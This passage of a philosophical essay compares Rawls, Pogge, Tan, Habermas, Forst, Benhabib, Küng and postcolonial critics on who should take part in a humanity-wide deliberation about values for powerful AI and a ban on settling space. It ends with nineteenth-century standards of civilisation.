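Some critics go further and argue that a decent people must be oppressive by Rawls's own account, because he held that a state can keep everyone loyal to one doctrine only by oppression. Maffettone replies that calling a use of power oppressive requires a standard for how a state should use power. Rawls was applying a liberal standard to liberal democracies. Applying it to Kazanistan assumes that every society ought to be liberal, which is the point in dispute. Maffettone also suggests that people who grow up under decent institutions might disagree less deeply than citizens of a free society. This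 clears Rawls of contradiction, but it does little to answer a dissenter who has her own standard and may ask why other peoples consider only her government's.

Rawls uses his comparison with the Catholic and Congregational churches to answer a slightly different objection, that rulers who deny equality at home cannot fairly claim it abroad. He adds that universities also differ in how they choose their presidents. Some consult recognised groups, others let every member vote, including undergraduates, and some give certain members extra votes. Outsiders may still have good reason to treat all these universities as equals.

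The comparison rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but it is less help to dissenters. A liberal state that consults the Catholic bishops also gives each Catholic a vote, so a Catholic who disagrees with the bishops about divorce can vote against their position. A dissenter from Kazanistan has no such second route in the Society of Peoples. The examples therefore support giving peoples a hearing, but not making them the only way their members can be heard.

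This third argument holds up better than the others, and it also applies to liberal governments. An American delegation appointed by the president would not speak for the Americans who voted for somebody else. They would be much better off than a dissenter in Riyadh, because they could criticise the delegation openly and replace the president at the next election. But they too would have no voice in a convention that met for a month and made a permanent decision.

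### Refusing equal standing without using force

One can reject Rawls's toleration without supporting the invasion of non-liberal countries. Tan separates judging a society unjust from acting on that judgment. Military intervention must meet further conditions, including proper authorisation, a reasonable chance of success and the failure of peaceful alternatives. Forced liberalisation would rarely meet them, and it might strengthen the opponents of reform. He says few cosmopolitans think an attack on a society is justified just because it is non-liberal.

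Tan favours peaceful measures, including open criticism, educational exchange, trade incentives and conditions for joining organisations such as the European Union. He would sometimes allow trade penalties, so his position still permits considerable pressure. Rawls would rule out even subsidies meant to encourage decent peoples to liberalise. They differ less on the underlying moral judgment. Freeman stresses that Rawls was no relativist and still regarded societies that fell short of his own principles of justice as unjust.

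Tan would keep non-liberal governments in the United Nations, because states need somewhere to talk and the alternative is war. In his view, a society can lack good standing and still keep its seat in a practical institution. In a humanity-wide deliberation, the same distinction would let the Chinese government explain its views without giving it the right to speak for everyone in China. Tan also cites Pogge's suggestion that other countries need not recognise an authoritarian government's right to borrow money or sell natural resources in its people's name. By the same reasoning, an autocrat's signature on an agreement about AI values would not show that the country's people had consented.

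Tan replies to the charge of imperialism that cosmopolitans offer reasons that others can come to share, and must revise their views when others have better reasons. He thinks criticism should run both ways, so the United Nations should be free to discuss capital punishment in the United States. This reply commits him to giving non-liberals a real hearing, because liberals who kept them out could not claim to be testing their principles against other people's reasons.

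### A deliberation whose members are persons

Pogge, Beitz and Tan did not design a humanity-wide deliberation, but their arguments suggest one very different from Rawls's. It would give a say to individuals, wherever they lived, instead of to governments. If organisers chose 1,000 participants by lot from the whole world, about 740 would live under autocracies and only about 70 in liberal democracies, based on V-Dem's figures. Rawls's rule would probably exclude most of those 740 at first, because few of their governments would qualify as decent. The cosmopolitans are less tolerant of non-liberal governments than Rawls is, but their approach would initially include many more of the people who live under them.

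People with non-liberal views would join the deliberation on the same terms as everyone else. A liberal state doesn't test its citizens' beliefs before letting them vote, and Pogge's comparison between a state and the world gives no reason to test participants here. A Saudi cleric and a Saudi atheist would have an equal say. The cleric could argue for religious government but couldn't claim to speak for the atheist.

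Religious and moral traditions would count through the people who belong to them. Hindus from India, Nepal and Britain could choose a common spokesperson, which Rawls's scheme does not provide for. Small groups would do badly in a lottery. One that picked 1,000 people would almost certainly include no Sami, though organisers could reserve seats for them. A normative individualist could accept reserved seats as a way of protecting individual Sami, but not as something owed to the Sami people apart from its members.

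Governments would be hard to leave out altogether. They control borders and communications, and some would punish citizens for what they said. A worldwide ban on settling space during the deliberation would also need their cooperation. The most likely arrangement might therefore be two bodies, one where individuals discuss values and one where governments negotiate the ban. Governments would have some power over the result, because they could threaten to end the ban if they disliked where the discussion was heading.

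The rules of the discussion would remain liberal. Each participant would have an equal voice, so a Muslim who believes that only qualified scholars may interpret revelation would have to accept that laypeople's votes on moral questions counted as much as the scholars'. Equal freedom of speech would also be settled before the deliberation began. If most participants voted to abolish it, Pogge's argument implies that the others should refuse, since he holds that the world's common institutions should not change with the strength of rival groups.

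## Discourse ethics and the right to justification

Pogge gives liberals, but not a Saudi cleric, a reason to avoid putting equal freedom of speech to a vote. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) thought the cleric had a reason too, because people in any culture who try to convince one another already rely on rules of open and equal discussion, whatever they believe about God or government. This is the starting point of *discourse ethics*, the view that a moral norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free discussion. His former student Rainer Forst turned the idea into a theory of rights.

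### Habermas's two principles

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, states two principles. One is the *discourse principle*, or (D), which holds that a norm can claim validity only if it "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse". A practical discourse is a discussion about how people should act, in which only reasons count.

The *universalisation principle*, or (U), is a test for moral norms. Suppose everyone followed a certain norm. The norm is valid if all concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects for "the interests and value-orientations of each individual". To test a ban on settling other star systems, for example, participants would ask how it would affect an engineer who has spent her life designing probes and a believer who thinks God wants humanity to fill the heavens.

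Acceptance here means being convinced, which Habermas distinguishes from signing a contract for one's own advantage. MacAskill's idea of trading parts of the universe would therefore not satisfy (D) just because everyone took the deal. But people might still be convinced that trade is a fair way to settle what they can't agree on.

A philosopher can work out alone what the parties to Rawls's original position would choose. Habermas thinks solitary reasoning fails when people live very differently, because nobody can imagine what everyone else's life is like. In a real discussion, a devout woman would explain for herself what her faith means to her. Others could question her account, and everyone would have to be willing to revise their own.

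Habermas also separates moral questions, about what norms are equally good for everyone, from ethical ones, about what makes a life good for a person or community. He expects any search for a shared idea of the good life in a pluralistic society to fail. If he is right, a long reflection would be more likely to produce rules for living with disagreement than to discover what is ultimately valuable.

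### From arguing to equal consideration

Habermas derives (U) from four things that he thinks people take for granted when they argue:

- Nobody may shut out a person who could make a relevant contribution.
- Everyone has an equal chance to contribute.
- Participants mean what they say.
- Only the better reasons, and no outer or inner coercion, lead people to say yes or no.

People often break these rules, but Habermas thinks they can't openly reject them while arguing. A minister who says "We convinced the villagers by arresting everyone who disagreed" contradicts himself, because arresting people is not a way of convincing them. Habermas assumes that every culture has some practice of argument and that nothing else could replace it.

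He then combines these rules with (D). If everyone concerned can speak on equal terms, anyone whose interests a proposal ignores will object, so only reasons that give everyone's interests equal weight can prevail. If nobody lies or threatens, only reasons can settle the matter. Everyone could therefore jointly accept the effects of a norm that survives such a discussion, as (U) requires.

Critics call this circular, because equality seems to be among the premises. Habermas replies that the four rules govern only the exchange of arguments and impose no duties outside it, so they are not moral rules. That answers the charge, but it also means that a ruler could follow the rules while debating with his theologians and never start a debate with his critics. Habermas's account begins with people who have already chosen to settle their conflicts by talking. He also concedes that (U) needs support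 from a theory of how societies modernise, which is open to dispute.

The first rule is also less inclusive than it looks. Muslim jurists who debate a ruling try to convince one another with reasons, but they may admit only qualified scholars to the discussion. Habermas could say that they have wrongly excluded laypeople with something relevant to contribute. The jurists could answer that untrained people have nothing relevant to contribute, and the rule alone doesn't settle who is right.

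### When the choice affects everyone, including later generations

Forst (2017), in *The Justification of Basic Rights*, quotes another version of Habermas's discourse principle, which requires that "all possibly affected persons" could agree. For decisions about space or very powerful AI, that includes all 8.2 billion people alive. If each spoke for one minute in turn, they would need about 15,600 years, longer than the 10,000 that MacAskill imagined.

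Organisers would therefore need many parallel discussions, with representatives to connect them. The principle allows this, since it depends on what people *could* accept. But somebody then has to judge what absent people could accept, and Habermas wanted real discussion to replace that kind of guesswork. Forst deals with this by requiring real procedures, careful judgment about what they ought to have produced, and rights that let people correct the procedures when the actual results differ from that judgment.

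Future generations can't take part. Forst writes that human beings who cannot yet reason, or no longer can, must still be treated based on reasons justifiable to them, given the best available account of their interests and needs. He does not mention future generations there, but the same approach would give them advocates.

A deeper difficulty is that the decision may shape the people who later judge it. If AI systems taught every child to approve of their founders' values, later generations would accept those values, and the decision would seem to pass the test. Habermas could object that such acceptance rests on inner coercion rather than better reasons. But every upbringing shapes a child's values, and Habermas's principles don't show how to distinguish education from manipulation.

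Habermas holds that any agreement is fallible and so should stay open to future objections. This seems to count against irreversible choices, even after a very long deliberation, because people might later show that a choice was wrong and be unable to undo it. But waiting also harms people, such as those who die of diseases that an earlier decision would have helped to cure.

### Forst's criteria and the step to human rights

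Forst thinks Habermas's rules of argument can't create a moral duty to justify anything to anyone, so he starts with a moral claim. In *The Right to Justification* (2012), he argues that everyone has a right not to live under norms or institutions that nobody can adequately justify to them. He regards this right as the basis of all others, and as the best modern reading of Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves.

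An adequate justification must meet two criteria. *Reciprocity* means that nobody may claim rights or privileges while denying them to others, or project their own values and interests onto others. *Generality* means that nobody may leave out anyone whom a norm affects.

Suppose a government reserves judgeships for men. A woman who objects is asking for nothing she would deny men, so her objection meets both criteria. A male judge who opposes reform to keep his advantage is defending a privilege. If he cites a scripture she does not accept, he is projecting his convictions onto her. Forst describes the right to justification as a qualified veto, because an objection can block a norm only if it also meets the criteria.

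This would help with the deadlock that threatened Rawls's equal peoples. Tonga could not block a settlement merely to get a bigger share, and a majority of small peoples could not simply outvote China and India. But someone must decide which objections qualify, and Forst leaves this to the people involved, who may disagree about it as much as about the original question.

Human rights, on this account, are the rights that nobody can deny to others while respecting both criteria. A government that restricts freedom of religion must justify the restriction to the believers who would suffer from it. Forst treats the list of human rights as something people have built up from their experience of injustice and can still revise, and he leaves each political community to work out its own laws and institutions. His list is still fairly demanding. It includes democratic participation and a basic standard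 of living, the latter partly because people need some resources before they can use a right to demand reasons.

### Demands for reasons inside non-liberal societies

Governments that reject human rights as Western often say that outsiders should respect the integrity of their culture. Forst argues that this integrity is worth respecting because members find their lives meaningful within the culture, so the appeal succeeds only if they accept the culture without coercion. When some of them ask why an institution should continue, the rulers owe them an answer. Rulers who respond with force are defending the culture against its members and can no longer appeal to its integrity.

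Forst concludes that the demand for justification comes from inside a society. Protesters don't need a philosophical theory of the person to make it, and they usually want a fairer version of their own society, not a copy of a Western one. He quotes the Indian feminist Uma Narayan on a daughter who sees her mother suffer in a patriarchal society, a pain that comes "earlier than school and 'Westernization'".

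Forst uses similar reasoning against Rawls. If Kazanistan deserves toleration because its people sincerely support its institutions, that reason no longer applies once some of them demand equal political rights. If everyone did support the hierarchy, outsiders would have much less to object to. In his 2017 paper, Forst adds that people have the right to justification even if they show no interest in it, so Kazanistan's citizens could still challenge the hierarchy later.

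Forst's argument is a good answer to rulers who claim to speak for a whole people while imprisoning some of them. It is weaker as a claim about what the protesters want, because someone can ask for reasons without asking to be treated as an equal. Chinese peasants who petitioned the emperor about a corrupt magistrate wanted him to do his duty as emperor. A citizen of Kazanistan might ask whether a law follows from the Qur'an and be satisfied with a careful interpretation. Forst could reply that people who are allowed to question a magistrate will eventually question the emperor, but he offers little evidence for this prediction.

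Besch (2015), in *On the Right to Justification and Discursive Respect*, objects that people can reasonably disagree about whether everyone deserves equal respect as a partner in discussion. If so, Forst's rights follow for those who already grant such respect, but he has not shown that everyone must grant it.

### Benhabib's interactive universalism

Seyla Benhabib, a Turkish-American philosopher, defends a looser version of discourse ethics. In *Situating the Self* (1992) she dropped (U), which she thought added little to (D) and the rules of discussion. She also cared less about reaching agreement than about maintaining relationships in which people can keep reasoning together.

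Benhabib calls her view interactive universalism. She thinks participants should see one another both as bearers of equal rights and as particular people with their own histories, needs and attachments. In a discussion of AI tutors, a Somali grandmother would have the same right to speak as everyone else, and the others would also need to understand what it would mean to her for her grandchildren to learn their religion from a machine. Benhabib also thinks the members of a culture tell conflicting stories about it, so an official delegate could not simply state the Somali view.

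Benhabib is more willing than Habermas to treat equal respect as a moral idea with a modern history, which its defenders must argue for. That makes her view easier to defend against the charge of circularity, but it also means that a cleric who rejects equality has not contradicted himself. In *The Right to Justification by Rainer Forst*, Benhabib (2015) criticises Forst's understanding of reciprocity and generality, though she accepts that they share the same basic approach.

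### Habermas on dialogue between cultures

In a history of philosophy published in 2019, Habermas returned to the suspicion that his principles are merely European. Chambers (2022) explains his answer in *Intercultural Dialogue and the Universal Claims of Post-Metaphysical Reason*. Habermas traces the major traditions to the Axial Age, around the middle of the first millennium BCE, when Buddhism, Confucianism and Greek philosophy, among others, emerged. He argues that all cultures now have to deal with modern science, bureaucracy and capitalism, but do so in different ways. In his view, the West, where faith and knowledge split apart, is in many respects an exception rather than a model for the rest. In a 2010 interview in The Immanent Frame, he called the West "one participant among others" and said that all participants must let others show them their blind spots.

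Habermas imagines a two-stage dialogue about principles of international justice. In the first stage, participants keep their religious reasons and look for norms on which their traditions converge, much as in an overlapping consensus. Even at this stage, they must put this common ground ahead of any claim to be the sole owners of revealed truth. Habermas thinks all the major worldviews have more or less reached this point. In the second stage, participants justify the norms with secular reasons that anybody could accept and anybody may challenge. He thinks this step is necessary because convergence can help people coordinate but can't fully justify a norm.

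Habermas admits this seems to give the secular West an unfair advantage, because the dialogue would test Western rules of reasoning while already following them. Chambers replies that the second stage describes what complete justification would take and is not an entry requirement. In the meantime, climate change, pandemics and financial crises force people from different cultures to work together, and they can learn from experience what makes agreements stable and fair. She thinks the West has much to learn too, including from postcolonial critics. The philosopher Amy Allen, who draws on them, argues that Habermas and Forst still rely on a flattering story of European progress.

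Chambers's reply works best for problems that recur. Governments that sign a poor climate treaty can see it fail and write a better one. But there might be no second chance to set the values of a very powerful AI system, so participants would have to trust the rules of discussion before experience had shown them to be fair.

### Equality without individualism

Forst denies that his theory depends on a liberal ideal of personal autonomy. A person need not choose her own values or question her upbringing. She only has to give and ask for reasons when actions affect people in morally important ways. A Carmelite nun, for example, can keep her vow of obedience all her life and still object if the state orders her convent to close.

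But the theory assumes equality. In some traditions a husband speaks for his household, or a scholar's judgment outweighs a layperson's, and people who live this way may see nothing arbitrary in it. Forst's criteria let such practices continue as long as everyone concerned accepts them, but nobody may impose them on a person who objects. On basic political matters he requires everyone to be an equal author of the rules, which in practice means equal liberties and a vote. He therefore reaches liberal conclusions from an idea of the person that many non-liberals could accept.

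### Taking part as a believer in revelation

A woman might believe that God forbids people to create artificial minds. Under (U), participants must take her conviction into account as a value-orientation, so they have to ask how living among such minds would affect her. But this treats her conviction as a fact about her and gives the others no reason to obey God, so she might well feel that they had missed the point.

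Habermas would let the woman use religious language in public debate, but he told Mendieta (2010), in *A Postsecular World Society*, that legislatures, governments and courts must justify their decisions with "universally acceptable reasons". Elsewhere he asks secular citizens to help translate religious arguments, which may contain insights those citizens lack. Someone might translate the prohibition into a warning that makers would have total control over minds that had no say in their own creation. An atheist could accept that argument, but it leaves out the woman's main reason, God's authority, and it would lose its force if engineers found a way to limit the makers' control.

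Forst similarly argues that a believer may believe that the prohibition comes from God, and live by it, but that reciprocity forbids her from imposing it on people who don't share her faith. The same limit applies to a utilitarian who wants to fill other galaxies with pure bliss.

Whether a believer can take part without giving anything up depends on what she thinks God requires. If revelation tells her what is true and how to live, she can keep all of those beliefs. If it also requires rulers to make unbelievers obey a religious prohibition, she must set that demand aside when the discussion turns to binding rules. She would be right to say that the terms of the discussion excluded the demand in advance. Habermas allows participants to debate what counts as a good argument, so she could propose different terms, but she would have to persuade unbelievers to adopt them.

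### A deliberation open to everyone affected

Habermas's and Forst's principles suggest who would take part in a long reflection, though neither of them designed one. It would admit everyone its results might affect, whatever kind of government they live under, and include advocates for later generations. This is close to the assembly that Pogge's view suggests, except that a lottery would not be enough, because people who were not chosen would still need a way to raise an objection that no member had thought of.

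Participants could offer any kind of reason, and the others would have to consider it, but only reasons that met Forst's two criteria could justify a rule for everyone. Participants could also discuss the good life, but their conclusions would guide only the people who found them convincing.

A rule could bind people who had not agreed to it if their objections failed the criteria. Suppose one country refused to sign a ban on settling space because it expected to get there first. Its objection would protect an advantage it wanted to deny to others, so the ban could still apply to it. If the country instead objected that the ban exempted the countries that wrote it, the others would have to change the ban.

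People would also be entitled to a say before the reflection began. In the foreword to Forst's *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification* (2014), David Owen explains that for Forst a political context exists wherever norms and institutions govern how a group of people live together, and that such a context could include all of humanity. A worldwide ban on settling space would create one, and everyone subject to the ban would have a right to help write it. The American-led convention, where other countries only provide input, would not satisfy this right even if its decisions were wise.

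## Interreligious projects and the search for shared values

Some religious thinkers would stop after the first stage of Habermas's dialogue between cultures, the search for norms on which traditions converge. They believe religions already share enough of a moral code to guide humanity, and that each believer can follow it for reasons based on their own faith. The best-known attempt to write this code down is a declaration that Hans Küng, a Swiss Catholic theologian, drafted for the 1993 Parliament of the World's Religions, a large interfaith meeting in Chicago.

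### How Küng wrote the declaration

Küng (1994), in *Historia, sentido y método de la Declaración en pro de una ética*, describes how the declaration came about. He urged the meeting's organisers, in a 1989 lecture in Chicago, to proclaim a new ethical consensus among the religions. Three years later they sent their director, Daniel Gómez-Ibáñez, to Germany to persuade him to write it. They had two or three pages in mind, but Küng wanted something more substantial. He replaced his planned summer seminar with a colloquium on human rights and the world's religions. The speakers included Li Zehou, a Chinese philosopher in exile, and Sulak Sivaraksa, a Thai Buddhist social reformer, along with Jewish, Hindu and Muslim scholars.

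Küng finished a full draft in July 1992 and sent it to experts for comment. Reviewers in Chicago then spent months on it, and he completed the final version in July 1993. By his count, more than a hundred people from all the major religions took part in the consultation, but the structure and style remained his own.

The delegates who met in Chicago had much less influence. The Associated Press reported in *World's religious leaders declare global ethic for humankind* (1993) that they could sign the text but not change it. Küng says the organisers had not planned any debate, but the delegates held one anyway, and a Muslim woman's motion to downgrade the text to a working draft failed. According to Hinduism Today's *Toward a Global Ethic* (1993), the leaders still did not accept the document "as is" and wanted to help write it. The organisers published it as "an initial declaration", which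 left it open to revision.

Gómez-Ibáñez recalls in *The Story a Year Later* that most of the roughly 212 leaders signed because they felt the world badly needed evidence of ethical agreement. They included the Dalai Lama, the Catholic cardinal of Chicago, the patriarch of Cambodian Buddhism, a prominent rabbi and a Muslim feminist.

### The principles and directives

The central demand of the Parliament of the World's Religions' *Towards a Global Ethic* (1993) is that "every human being must be treated humanely". The signatories add the golden rule, that people should treat others as they wish others to treat them, and draw from it four directives, each based on an ancient commandment:

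- Non-violence and respect for life (do not kill)
- Solidarity and a just economic order (do not steal)
- Tolerance and a life of truthfulness (do not lie)
- Equal rights and partnership between men and women (do not commit sexual immorality)

In July 2018, after months of consultation, the Parliament's trustees approved a fifth directive, which covers sustainability and care for the Earth and commands people not to be greedy.

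Opponents of space settlement could quote the first directive, in which the signatories accept a special responsibility for the cosmos, particularly with future generations in mind, and say that human dominance over it should not be encouraged. The signatories were probably not thinking of other star systems, though. Supporters could quote the fifth directive, which says that many traditions give humans a distinctive role and oblige them to use their knowledge and skill for the common good.

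### What Küng left out and what delegates disputed

Küng reluctantly left God out of the declaration, because Buddhists would not have signed one made in God's name. A protest in Chicago confirmed his concern. After several speakers had described all religions as paths to God, a group of Buddhist leaders objected that the Buddha was a human being who reached enlightenment, and suggested expressions such as "Great Being" instead. The declaration refers to an "Ultimate Reality". Küng also avoided quoting scripture, because every group would have wanted its own verses included.

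He left out abortion and euthanasia too, on which believers disagree even within a single religion, and he did not mention women priests. Three other matters caused disputes among the delegates:

- *Self-defence.* Bosnian Muslims were under attack at the time, and some delegates thought that the passage on non-violence made too little of the right to fight back. Küng answered that he had chosen a middle course. The text calls for peaceful solutions, but also says that an international order of peace needs defending and that people should resist oppression non-violently "whenever possible".
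- *Women.* Some delegates objected to the directive on equality, mostly in private. Küng admitted that it challenged many Muslims and Hindus and very conservative Christians.
- *Western bias.* Some delegates found the text "too Western", apparently because it lacked ideas such as cosmic consciousness and the unity of the soul with the universe. Küng replied that these ideas were controversial even in India. He accepted that a Thai monk or an ayatollah would have written something quite different.

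On women, Küng answered that believers should apply the old commandments to the present and ask what Jesus or Muhammad would say if he came back. That is an argument for reforming the traditions, and it fits poorly with the signatories' statement that they are confirming an existing consensus.

### Agreeing on norms but not on reasons

The signatories say they each affirm the declaration on their own religious or ethical grounds. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, had looked for this kind of agreement in 1947, when another UN body was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The anthropologist Mark Goodale describes this effort in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 surveys about the principles behind human rights and received about sixty replies. Respondents included Gandhi, the Confucian philosopher Lo Chung-Shu and the composer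 Arnold Schoenberg. Their views differed, and the British poet and critic Herbert Read wrote that rights did not seem to him to exist "on the universal scale".

The survey had little effect on the Universal Declaration. Most members of the drafting commission had apparently never heard of the survey, and in December 1947 the commission voted eight to four against distributing UNESCO's report to member states. Later writers have read much more into the episode than the record supports, according to *UNESCO and the United Nations Rights of Man Declaration*, an article in the journal *Humanity*.

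The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction to the selection of replies that UNESCO published in 1949. He told of people with violently opposed ideologies who had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. Maritain was certain that only his own justification for human rights was sound, but he could still agree in practice with people who were just as certain of theirs. A cleric could take part on these terms without ranking common ground above revelation, a ranking that Habermas would require.

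The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor developed the idea for a workshop in Bangkok. Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, compares it to Rawls's overlapping consensus, but asks whether the norms themselves need to take a Western form. He separates three things that usually come together in the West:

1. A norm of conduct, such as the norm against killing.
2. A legal form, such as an individual's "right to life". A right gives its holder some control, because she can help to enforce it and can in principle waive it.
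3. A philosophy that explains the norm, such as the idea that society rests on the consent of free individuals.

A culture might accept the norm without the legal form, or the legal form without the philosophy. Taylor suspects that both the legal form and the philosophy will have to change somewhat before the whole world can agree.

His main example is a reform movement in Thai Buddhism, to which Küng's adviser Sulak belonged. These Buddhists hold that each person must seek enlightenment for herself, and they take the traditional principle of non-violence to mean that rulers should coerce people as little as possible. They end up supporting democracy and human rights, but they don't start from the Western picture of an individual who owns rights and asserts them against others.

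In *Are There "Human Rights" in Buddhism?*, the Buddhist scholar Damien Keown notes that neither Sanskrit nor Pali, the languages of the early Buddhist texts, has a word for a right in the sense of a personal entitlement. Buddhist teaching says that a husband should support his wife, not that she has a right to his support. Keown thinks the right is implicit in the duty. The difference could still matter in practice, because a wife who has a right to support can demand it herself, while one who is only owed a duty may have to wait for somebody to remind her husband.

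According to the Carnegie Council's summary of the workshop, *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), Taylor also advised human rights campaigners not to present equality for women as a radical break with the past in cultures that resist it, because this could provoke a fundamentalist backlash. Another participant, Donald Emmerson, pointed out that people in authoritarian states have little room to reach any consensus. People there might seem to accept a norm only because they are afraid to question it.

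### Religious statements on AI

The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020, together with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The document calls for AI that is transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders signed at a ceremony in Hiroshima in 2024. Like most of the delegates in Chicago, these later signatories signed a text that others had written.

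In July 2026 the Muslim Council of Elders, a body of scholars based in Abu Dhabi, co-hosted a session at a UN summit on AI in Geneva. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported that it was the first event at that summit to bring religious leaders and the technology industry together. Chinmay Pandya, a Hindu leader, said that technology shows what people can do, while religious and ethical values help them decide what they should do. He wanted decisions about dignity, freedom and moral responsibility to remain with humans. The participants agreed that governing AI would take a partnership of governments, companies, universities and religious leaders, but the article mentions no specific rule they adopted.

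In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a major teaching letter), on protecting the human person in the age of AI. In an address to AI scientists on October 30, he said that humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Catholic World News, in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), also reports that he said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world now needs institutions to apply them.

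The Chicago signatories likewise affirmed that the truth they were declaring "is already known, but yet to be lived". MacAskill, by contrast, proposed the long reflection because he doubts that people already know what is right. The history of slavery gives each view some support. For many centuries, people who knew the golden rule owned slaves. Küng could say that they failed to live by what they knew, while MacAskill could say that they had not yet discovered that the rule covered the people they enslaved.

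### Whether the common ground is too thin

The golden rule describes how to treat others but does not define who the others are. Among the versions Küng collected, a Jain text extends the rule to all the creatures in the world, while a saying of Muhammad refers to what a believer wishes for his brother, and neither obviously covers an artificial mind.

Agreement that rests on different reasons is most reliable in familiar cases. A Christian who believes that humans bear God's image and a Buddhist who wants to relieve suffering will both condemn torture. If engineers built an AI system that could suffer, the Buddhist's reason would apply to it and the Christian's might not. Their agreement about torture would not settle how to treat the system, because they never agreed on why torture is wrong. This is a serious weakness in a long reflection, since many of its questions would be new.

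The word "dignity", which appears in nearly all the religious statements on AI, may hide a similar disagreement. Taylor reports that Yasuaki Onuma, a Japanese scholar of international law, objected to calling human dignity a universal value because the term is so closely tied to Western philosophy. Onuma preferred to speak of the pursuit of spiritual and material well-being, which Taylor thought might be too vague. Taylor concluded that people may never find the right name for what they share, but can manage without one if they agree on how to act.

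Küng answers the criticism that a global ethic is too thin by saying that it is only a minimum. Believers still have their scriptures for everything else, and he expected the minimum to grow as the religions talked. The fifth directive, on caring for the environment, is evidence that it can. Gómez-Ibáñez explains that the original text left out abortion, euthanasia, genetic manipulation and organ transplants because nobody had found agreement on them, and that agreement on the environment emerged later. One new directive in 25 years is slow, although at that rate a reflection lasting 10,000 years would produce another 400. But the environment was a relatively easy case, and the declaration still has no directive on abortion.

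### Whether leaders can speak for believers

The Pluralism Project notes in *Parliament of Religions, 1993 and Beyond* that the leaders in Chicago signed as individuals. The Dalai Lama's signature did not commit other Buddhists, and no one person could have signed for all Hindus or all Sunni Muslims. The organisers also had to decide which groups counted as religions. The Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of Chicago withdrew its sponsorship because some participating groups did not believe in God or a supreme being.

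A religious body may also have close ties to a government. Al Bayan's report on the Muslim Council of Elders' other meetings in Geneva (2026) came from the Emirates' state news agency, and in it international officials praise the Emirates as a model of tolerance. The council's views on AI may still be sincere, but a Muslim who opposed the Emirati government might not want the council to represent her.

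Marcus Braybrooke, a historian of the interfaith movement, offers a partial answer in *Interfaith's Foundational Document*, where he says that the signatories were making a personal commitment and inviting others to join them, not telling their followers what to do. He and a colleague later asked members of different faiths to show how the directives were grounded in their own traditions. According to the Dialogue Institute's *Related Documents*, Leonard Swidler, an American scholar who translated Küng's text into English, went further and wrote a separate draft that communities could use as a template for developing their own ethic.

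Swidler's method is better for a long reflection because it would show whether ordinary believers reached the same norms without being given a finished text. But it would take much longer, and it would work only where people could safely disagree with their clergy. Without it, religious leaders can explain what their tradition teaches but can't consent on behalf of its members.

### Whether secular people have a place

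The Chicago declaration is addressed to everyone, "whether religious or not". Küng discussed it with non-believers and tried to write it so that atheists could accept it without accepting its religious basis. But its signatories speak as religious people who base their lives on an Ultimate Reality, and secular people were invited to join them after the text was complete. Religious people complain of much the same treatment when liberals set the terms of a discussion and then invite them in.

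Maritain's and Taylor's approach handles this better, because it treats secular humanism as one more outlook with its own reasons. UNESCO sent its survey to both believers and non-believers. Secular groups can also take up a religious text. Dumont (2026) reports in *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* that Nobel laureates, scientists, human rights campaigners and religious leaders met in Rome in July 2026 and signed a declaration inspired by the pope's encyclical. They said that AI must not be left to military or commercial interests alone, and atheists can agree with that.

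### A deliberation among traditions

These projects suggest a third kind of member for a long reflection, besides Rawls's peoples and Pogge's individuals. Religious and ethical traditions would take part in their own right, even if they crossed national borders. Tibetan Buddhists would not need the Chinese government to speak for them, and a tradition could take part whether or not its home country held elections. Secular outlooks would take part on the same terms, at least on Taylor's version. The hardest problem would be deciding what counts as a tradition and who represents it.

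Participants could give any reasons they liked, including scripture, without translating them into secular terms. A woman who believes that God forbids artificial minds could say so. Her reason would persuade her fellow believers, but a ban would enter the common code only if people from other traditions supported it for their own reasons. She would give up less than under Habermas's rules, but the ban might still fail because too few traditions supported it.

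The signatories in Chicago call their standards irrevocable and valid for all humans, but the declaration gives nobody the power to enforce them. It appeals to conscience, and the signatories doubted that laws alone could create a better world. An appeal to conscience would suit the part of a long reflection that concerns how people should live, but not the ban on irreversible choices during the reflection. Braybrooke recalls that Robert Muller, a former UN official, thought the Parliament had fallen short because it created no permanent body to carry on the work. Even with such a body, the religions would need governments to enforce the ban, including governments that had imprisoned some of their members.

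## Postcolonial and decolonial critiques of universal deliberation

Küng consulted people from all the major religions, but some delegates in Chicago still found his text too Western. Postcolonial and decolonial writers would expect that complaint about almost any project that claims to speak for humanity. Postcolonial scholars, many of them from South Asia and the Middle East, study how European empires shaped the ideas of both rulers and subjects. Decolonial writers, mainly from Latin America, argue that the colonial ranking of peoples and their knowledge has outlasted the empires.

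Postcolonial and decolonial critics make four charges, and one could accept some without the others. They argue that empires used universal standards to shut peoples out, that liberal theories of progress place all peoples on one path with Europe in front, that formal discussion favours those who already know how to talk that way, and that holding a single forum means assuming everyone lives in a single world.

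### The standard of civilisation

In the nineteenth century, European governments and lawyers held that only civilised states could be full members of international society. Fidler (2001), in *The Return of the Standard of Civilization*, lists six requirements, following the scholar Gerrit Gong. A country had to:

1. guarantee basic rights to foreign nationals
2. have a bureaucracy that could run the government and organise defence
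3. have Western-style courts and written laws
4. be able to conduct diplomacy
5. obey international law
6. conform to Western customs and norms

According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, nobody ever codified the criteria for counting as civilized, and in practice Europeans measured other countries against whatever forms of government Europe had at the time. The standard therefore kept changing as countries tried to meet it.

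James Lorimer, a law professor in Edinburgh, stated one of the harshest versions of the idea in *The Institutes of the Law of Nations* (1883). He divided humanity into the civilised, the barbarous and the savage. Domestic law withholds full rights from children, people with severe mental disabilities and criminals, and Lorimer argued that international law could refuse to recognise whole communities on similar grounds.

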